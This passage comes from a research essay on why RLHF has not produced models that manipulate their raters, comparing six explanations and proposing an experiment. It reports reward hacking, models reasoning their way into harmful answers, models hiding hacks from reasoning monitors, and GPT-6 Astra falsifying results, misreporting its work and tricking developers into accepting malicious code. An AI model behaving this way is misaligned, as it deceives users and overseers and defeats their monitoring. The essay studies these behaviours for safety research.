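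Wang and colleagues suggest that such spread occurs because a model trained on many small shortcuts learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and this lesson transfers. However, not every model that learns to hack goes on to misbehave widely. In 2026, Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt reported reward hacking without egregious misalignment in a model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

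### Starting from human text

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI is easy to control" (2023) that developers will find it easy to give AI systems human values, partly because a language model learns those values from human text well before it has dangerous abilities. The researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, notes in a reply from the same year, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that the two put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1 percent.

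*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic says that human-like behavior seems to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. Since Claude 3, it has also used "character training," which aims to give the model traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness.

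If this picture is right, a model may interpret its training much as a reader interprets a story. When a character gives mostly good answers to requests for recipes and corrected emails, the most natural interpretation is that the character is helpful and honest. A character who studies the rater's weaknesses would give the same answers, but that interpretation is much less obvious.

A rough calculation shows how strong this protection might be. Suppose the honest helper starts out 100 times as probable as a character who says whatever gets approval. Approving an answer that both would be equally likely to write doesn't change those odds, but approving a falsehood that the approval-seeker is twice as likely to write halves them. Seven such falsehoods would reduce the odds from 100 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, unless rewarded honesty raised them again. The honest character would remain more probable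 after many easy ratings, but perhaps not after a consistent run of rewarded falsehoods.

The same reasoning could explain why framing mattered in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. If the instructions allow cheating, a good character would cheat too, so rewarding the model for cheating teaches it little about its character. But the permission may only work if it comes with the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports Jose and Stastny's finding that training a model on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehavior once the model learned to hack.

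One critic of Belrose and Pope objects that graders wouldn't necessarily like a system just because its answers please them. Human text contains flatterers, salespeople and con artists as well as honest helpers, so when a model is rewarded for a falsehood, the closest pattern it has already learned may not be that of an honest helper. Much of the sycophancy in chat models seems to predate RLHF, which suggests that models can learn sycophantic characters from human text.

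### When rewards oppose the character

Raters sometimes mistakenly reward behavior that a model's character is supposed to rule out. Khursheed and colleagues tested how well a trained character withstands this. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favor America. The last two made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution, because it had neither preference before.

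The researchers taught the rules through documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. The model then almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. It also hacked less on simple text tasks where it could see how its answer would be scored, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful."

They then deliberately rewarded two kinds of rule-breaking. In the first experiment, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as math problems. The original gpt-oss-20b answered 8 percent of these requests harmfully at the start and 82 percent after 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 percent by then, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the increase further, but they still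 reached 65 percent.

Training slowed about as much when the model's constitution left out the rule against harm, so that rule in particular was not the cause either.

In the second experiment, the models trained on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. On a set of tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The character-trained models learned to hack too, and mixing in questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, did not reduce the hacking. On the simple text tasks, however, the character-trained models hacked only about half as often as the original model after the same training.

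The character had its largest effect on the models' reasoning. The character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply before 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model. In one case, the argument was that the weapon was "just a small weapon." Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded the harmful answers, but the excuses were a side effect. They had earlier taught the models to consult their rules while reasoning, which may be why the models argued about the rules instead of ignoring them.

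These excuses could help a monitor that reads the reasoning. But in the programming experiment, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on one of the two sets of tasks, apparently because those models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. In a separate study that Khursheed and colleagues cite, models that were trained to oppose cheating but learned to hack anyway also produced more hacks that went unmentioned in their reasoning.

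The experiments used one fairly small model, with one round of character training for each version of the constitution, and the rewards were unusually blunt. Half of the prompts in the first experiment used the math disguise, and every programming task in the second could be hacked. Raters reward falsehoods far less consistently than these experiments rewarded bad behavior. In some earlier studies of milder training, a trained character largely survived later reinforcement learning, while in others it faded or a small amount of conflicting data erased it.

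Character training therefore plausibly explains why good behavior persists where ratings mostly agree with it. It explains less well why manipulation is absent on prompts where raters consistently prefer a falsehood, because there the reward would work against the character. The character partly survived outside the rewarded tasks, which gives the view some support. After training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on a separate honesty test, while the character-trained models lied only slightly more. After training on programming tasks, however, one of the two character-trained models lied more on that test.

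### Knowing people and manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant claim in *Thoughts on Human Models* that modelling people is close to manipulating them, a claim that depends on how closeness is measured. They measure it by how far a system might end up from its intended design because of bugs or its designers' confusion. A system that understands people well needs only a small error of this kind to start using that understanding against them.

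Garrabrant discussed the claim with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in a conversation published in 2021. He still thought that modelling people could turn into manipulating them fairly easily, but by then his main concern was that overseers would struggle to tell the two apart. They could treat any reasoning about people as a warning sign in a system that is only supposed to think about physics, but if the system is supposed to understand people, they would have to distinguish acceptable reasoning about people from unacceptable reasoning.

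Shah thought that how much a system models people depends more on its task than on whether people supply the feedback. A sales system needs to know a lot about people however developers train it, while a physics system needs to know little. Garrabrant replied that people often judge how a system reasons as well as its results, and that this feedback carries information about the judges. Shah accepted the point. His admittedly made-up estimate was that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system perhaps 1 percent more.

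They agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people. Their disagreement was mostly about how well oversight could cope, and Shah was more optimistic. He also thought that a system's ignorance of people would no longer protect anyone once it became capable enough. If such a system sought more resources, it would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

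All chat models learn a great deal about people from human text, and current ones can out-persuade experts when asked. Yet nobody has documented one deliberately manipulating its raters on a large scale. Knowledge of people is clearly not enough to produce noticeable manipulation, and critics are right to reject any version of the prediction that assumes it is.

Garrabrant's later concern still holds despite this evidence, because it is about what overseers can detect. For instance, the probe that Wen and colleagues used did little better than guessing at identifying their models' wrong programs. *Thoughts on Human Models* also describes a pressure toward fooling people that doesn't depend on what the system knows. If developers reject each version whose flaws they notice and keep adjusting until the output looks right, they favor versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant thought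 this pressure was weaker than the pressure in training itself, but it can operate even if the system doesn't have reward as a goal or a model of the people it fools.

### Cotra's test for critics

Cotra said she would change her mind if critics could repeatedly predict how a model would fail to use an ability that training rewards, as with the model that approaches purple objects instead of red ones.

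She reasoned that a capable model that doesn't play the training game passes up reward. Anyone who expects this is claiming to know a particular way training consistently falls short, so they should be able to say what the model will do instead. She expected even people much more optimistic than she was to find such results hard to produce.

The experiments so far do not pass this test:

- Denison and colleagues rarely saw a model tamper with its reward code, but they had not trained it on the task in which tampering would have paid. The result is about what spreads from other training, not about a rewarded ability that a model failed to use.
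- MacDiarmid and colleagues could change how misbehavior spread by changing the instructions. The model went on using the ability that training rewarded, which was cheating.
- Khursheed and colleagues gave models a character that opposed the rewarded behavior, which is about as favorable a setting as critics could ask for. The models learned the behavior anyway.

The good record of RLHF doesn't pass this test either. Nobody has shown, for a large set of real prompts, that raters would have rewarded a falsehood the model could have written, and then predicted what the model would write instead.

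Critics can fairly object that the test assumes a model could get more reward by deceiving raters. If honest answers already earn the highest ratings, a model that stays honest gives up no reward. The test applies only to those who think models will stay honest even when deception would earn higher ratings.

Turner's essay does offer these critics a specific mechanism. He argued that real systems never try most of the actions open to them, so training can't reinforce those actions however much reward they would earn. His argument predicts how training falls short, but only in terms of what a model won't do. The prediction is also fragile, because the coding runs by Deng and colleagues showed that a hack can be rare at first and still take over once a model has found it. To pass Cotra's test, critics would also have to predict what a model will do, for example that it will admit it is unsure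 on questions where a confident falsehood has repeatedly earned more reward.

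## What each explanation predicts for stronger models, and which tests would separate them

Critics of the prediction have not yet made the specific, repeated forecasts that Cotra asked for. But each of the six explanations for the absence of manipulation implies something different about stronger models.

| Explanation | What must change for manipulation to appear | Is greater capability enough? | Onset | Early signs |
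|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | Models reliably predict raters' errors and their own chance of getting caught | Yes | Gradual for falsehoods that work on most people, sudden for risky deception | Clumsy attempts that raters catch |
| KL penalty | Developers weaken the penalty, or start from a model that already manipulates sometimes | Only if the starting model then attempts manipulation more often | Sudden, once the penalty is low enough | Rare habits spread when the penalty falls |
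| Weak optimization | Runs get longer, sample more answers or reward whole conversations | Usually not, though a model that plans finds exploits sooner | A long quiet period, then a fast rise | Isolated exploits in training logs |
| Easy rating tasks | Raters judge work that models often get wrong and people struggle to check | No, it depends on the tasks | Gradual, one kind of task at a time | Raters accept more wrong answers on the hardest prompts |
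| Rating pipeline | Feedback comes from people the model can recognize | No | Abrupt, after a change in the source of feedback | The model treats different people differently |
| Mistaken threat model | Training makes the model aim at ratings, or rewards falsehoods consistently | No | Never, or a gradual growth of rewarded habits | Exploits of errors that training never rewarded |

If manipulation has been rare because models have lacked the skill, that barrier should disappear as models improve, even if nothing else changes. In Steinhardt's example, honesty earns 6 points. A deceptive model averages 5.95 points if it escapes detection 90 percent of the time and about 6.1 if it escapes 93 percent of the time, so a small gain in skill makes deception score higher than honesty.

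A weaker KL penalty could have an equally abrupt effect. Suppose again that manipulation starts at one answer in a million and earns D more reward than honesty. If D/β is 9, manipulation makes up 0.8 percent of answers at the optimum. Halving β raises that share to 98.5 percent. Weak optimization also predicts a sudden change, but because most of the delay comes before training first rewards a manipulative answer.

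The easy-task explanation predicts a slower change, because different kinds of work become hard to check at different times. Under the pipeline explanation, the timing depends on companies' decisions. A developer can start training on users' reactions in a single update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Critics who think the prediction rested on a mistaken picture of training expect no deliberate manipulation from ordinary RLHF, however capable the model. In a milder version of their view, consistently rewarding falsehoods would eventually overcome a model's honest character. If a model began to exploit rater errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, that would be evidence against both versions.

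### Where the predictions conflict

Researchers could keep the raters and the training fixed and vary only the model's capability. If models have not manipulated raters on a large scale because they are too weak, stronger models should exploit raters more. If the reason is that the tasks are easy, stronger models should exploit raters less on the same prompts, because they can answer more of them correctly.

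The closest existing test used AI graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeated its medical experiment with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weak grader, the share of new credits that stronger judges rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. Capability made no visible difference within that range, whereas Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had found that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more. All three models came from one family, and each setting had only one training run, so the result is suggestive at most.

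A second comparison varies the amount of optimization and keeps the model fixed. The KL-penalty and weak-optimization explanations both predict more exploitation as optimization increases. The same study supports this, but only for the weak grader. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with that grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Whether more optimization is dangerous therefore depends on how good the grader is.

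Giving raters better information should make the most difference if easy rating tasks have been protecting them. In the study of AI graders, the weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. Across all runs, 36 percent of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35 percent to answers where the grader assumed something unstated, and 29 percent to answers that matched the criterion only loosely. If people resemble these graders, better information would reduce exploitation without ending it, and longer training might still amplify what remained.

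The explanations also differ on whether a model will exploit people's errors, the reward model's errors, or flaws in a scoring program. The pipeline explanation predicts that models will exploit the reward model first, because the policy has no contact with the raters. Critics of the threat model expect training to produce habits that aren't aimed at exploiting anything.

Wang and colleagues propose that models move on to more serious kinds of exploit as they become more capable. But their most serious category includes tricks with camera angles, which the robot hand found in 2017 without any understanding of people. The kind of exploit a model finds is therefore an unreliable measure of its capability.

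Comparing the verdicts of the reward model, raters, experts and tests is a more direct way to find out what a model exploits. Answers that the reward model scores highly but raters reject exploit the reward model. Wrong answers that only experts reject exploit raters' errors, and programs that pass tests only because they contain the expected outputs exploit the tests. These comparisons don't show whether the model intended to exploit anything.

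Models may also target people less often because people do less of the rating. Yang and colleagues describe a ladder of training methods that runs from people judging individual answers to what they present as an ideal case, in which models, rewards and tasks develop together with little continuing human input. As developers move up this ladder, there will be fewer raters to manipulate, so an absence of rater manipulation will become weaker evidence for any of the six explanations.

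### How the explanations can work together

Most of the explanations can be true at once. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a manipulative answer by exp(D/β), where D is that answer's advantage in reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Each explanation affects one part of this calculation. Weak models and honest characters lower the starting odds. Easy tasks, well-run pipelines and a model's clumsiness at manipulation lower D. A stronger KL penalty raises β. A short run stops before reaching the optimum.

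Because these effects multiply, removing one restraint may change very little while removing two changes a great deal:

| Starting probability | D/β | Share of manipulative answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.015 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1.5 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.2 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 69 percent |

If an experiment only weakened the penalty, or only used a stronger model, researchers could find almost no manipulation and wrongly conclude that the factor they varied was unimportant. They could make the same mistake with the history of commercial models, because developers have usually relaxed some restraints while tightening others.

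The explanations still conflict in two ways. If models don't manipulate raters because they are too weak, a stronger model should manipulate more on the same prompts, but if the reason is that the tasks are easy, it should manipulate less. The view that models lack only the ability to manipulate also contradicts the strong claim that RLHF will never make them aim at ratings.

### What the newest models show

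OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with a *Safety overview* (2026) that describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the detailed results, including some from Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

| Test | Result | Who might be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks chosen to tempt the model into false reports about its work | GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports four times as often as Astra | The user |
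| A question that needs a search tool, which is unavailable | Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra | The user |
| Replays of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex | 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, covering all kinds of misbehavior | Employees, in the cases that involved deception |
| Apollo's simulated research task | Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, Astra in 17 of 10,000 | The researchers |
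| AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges | Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs | Developers of open-source software |

None of these tests involved a paid rater, and none compared a model before and after RLHF. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from its pretraining data to its grading during reinforcement learning. The results therefore can't show whether RLHF caused the deception or its decline.

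They do suggest that deception depends on more than capability. OpenAI later added results for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity and slightly worse at debugging research code. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports in coding nearly eight times as often. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the newer model.

It is less clear how much the models improved. Some critics doubt OpenAI's claim because it released Sol and Astra less than two months apart and may have trained them in similar ways. The flags in the Codex replays came from a monitor that read the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the decline in flags could therefore be due to less revealing reasoning.

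Awareness of testing also complicates the evidence. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo had only three days to run its tests and does not regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way. But in the Codex replays, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test.

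The AISI result most resembles tailored manipulation. In some runs, Astra invented identities and made legitimate contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust, then tried to get them to accept malicious code. If optimization is weak, RLHF would rarely discover a strategy with so many steps, so it matters that Astra used one without being told to deceive anyone. But language models simulated the whole environment, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. Astra was also trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and no rating was at stake. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs.

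OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not continue the improvement, and the company shelved it after planning to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

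In these cases the model gave false accounts to users and testers, but nobody has reported that it did so to raise its ratings. The cause is unknown. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. OpenAI evidently thinks training can fix the problem, but that doesn't show that training on human ratings caused it.

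Anthropic's assessments are also mostly favorable, although in 2025 the company found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes lied by omission about Anthropic when given fake search results. In 2026, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that its more capable recent models were better aligned than Sonnet 5, which is the opposite of the pattern expected if models failed to manipulate raters only because they were too weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

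The company's estimate of risk has not fallen along with these measurements. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi quotes its judgment that the risk from misalignment is very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. This is consistent with the measurements, because a more capable model can misbehave less often and still do more damage when it does. The sycophancy results describe how models treat users. Like OpenAI's results, they do not measure what raters would have accepted or separate the effects of RLHF from those of the rest of training.

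### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A good test would vary the suspected causes together and check raters' verdicts against answers that the raters never see. It could combine four factors:

- Model strength: three models of different sizes from one family.
- KL penalty: a high value of β, a low one and zero.
- Training length: evaluations of each run at the start, the middle and the end.
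- Rater information: one group gets a few minutes and only the answer or a log. Another gets the source material, good tools and more time.

The three models, three penalties and two groups of raters make 18 training runs. The tasks should include questions about long texts, programming problems with thorough hidden tests, and agents' reports on work whose outcome the researchers know. Each group's ratings would train its own reward models. New raters with the same information as that group would then judge the answers without knowing which model or stage of training produced them.

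The main measure would be the share of wrong answers that raters accept. Comparing this share across all wrong answers would be misleading, because a model that improves is left with errors on harder questions, which raters may find harder to judge. The comparison should therefore use questions that a model gets wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. Control runs, trained on the true answers, would show how much of any change comes from better writing in general. If F is the rise in accepted wrong answers after training on ratings and F₀ the rise in the control run, the effect of the ratings is

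F − F₀.

Before training, the researchers should also ask each model to write convincing falsehoods and have raters compare them with its honest answers. Otherwise, a lack of manipulation might only mean that honest answers already earned the highest ratings. This step would address critics' objection to Cotra's test.

| Result | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|
| The effect is larger in stronger models with the same penalty, training length and raters | Weak models |
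| The effect is larger with a smaller β after equally long training | KL penalty |
| The effect keeps growing until the end of training, at every β | Weak optimization |
| The effect appears mainly with poorly informed raters, on questions the model usually gets wrong | Easy rating tasks |
| The effect grows when prompts describe the rater | Rating pipeline |
| There is no effect, even though raters preferred the requested falsehoods | Mistaken threat model |

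Testing the pipeline prediction requires extra runs in which prompts include a short, accurate description of the person who will rate the answer. The last result in the table also needs a further check, since training can't reinforce falsehoods that a model never writes. In a few runs, researchers could insert the requested falsehoods into 1 percent of the answers. If the falsehoods earned more reward and spread, a lack of examples would explain why the model hadn't learned to write them before. If they disappeared despite earning more reward, that would be the best evidence yet against the threat model.

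The KL penalty and weak optimization may be the same explanation. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, so the experiment should record how far each policy has moved from its starting model. If raters accept equally many wrong answers from any two policies that have moved equally far, the distance matters, and how developers limit it makes little difference.

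Evaluation would mainly take human judging time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of wrong answers accepted requires about 385 wrong answers in each group compared. With as many correct answers mixed in, the main runs would need about 32,000 verdicts, or roughly 5,400 hours at ten minutes each. A smaller version with two models, two penalties and evaluations only at the start and end would take about 1,500 hours, ten times as many as Wen and colleagues used. Collecting the ratings for training, repeating runs, and measuring how the factors interact would add to these totals.

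Existing studies cover parts of the design. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators but did not vary the model's strength. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and the amount of optimization, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* varied model size, training length and grader quality, but both studies used models in place of people. Williams and colleagues also simulated their users. None of these studies shows how the factors combine when people give the ratings.

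Even the full experiment would not show what has happened in commercial training. To learn that, outsiders would need to know which penalties developers used, how many answers they sampled, what raters could see, and how raters judged wrong answers from before and after RLHF. Models that a company decided not to release would be especially informative. OpenAI, for example, could check whether the people and automatic graders involved in training GPT-6.1 Astra scored its false accounts of its work above honest ones. If people did, their ratings would be a likely cause of the deception. If only the automatic graders did, the problem would lie in those graders. If neither did, the behavior must have come from elsewhere in training.
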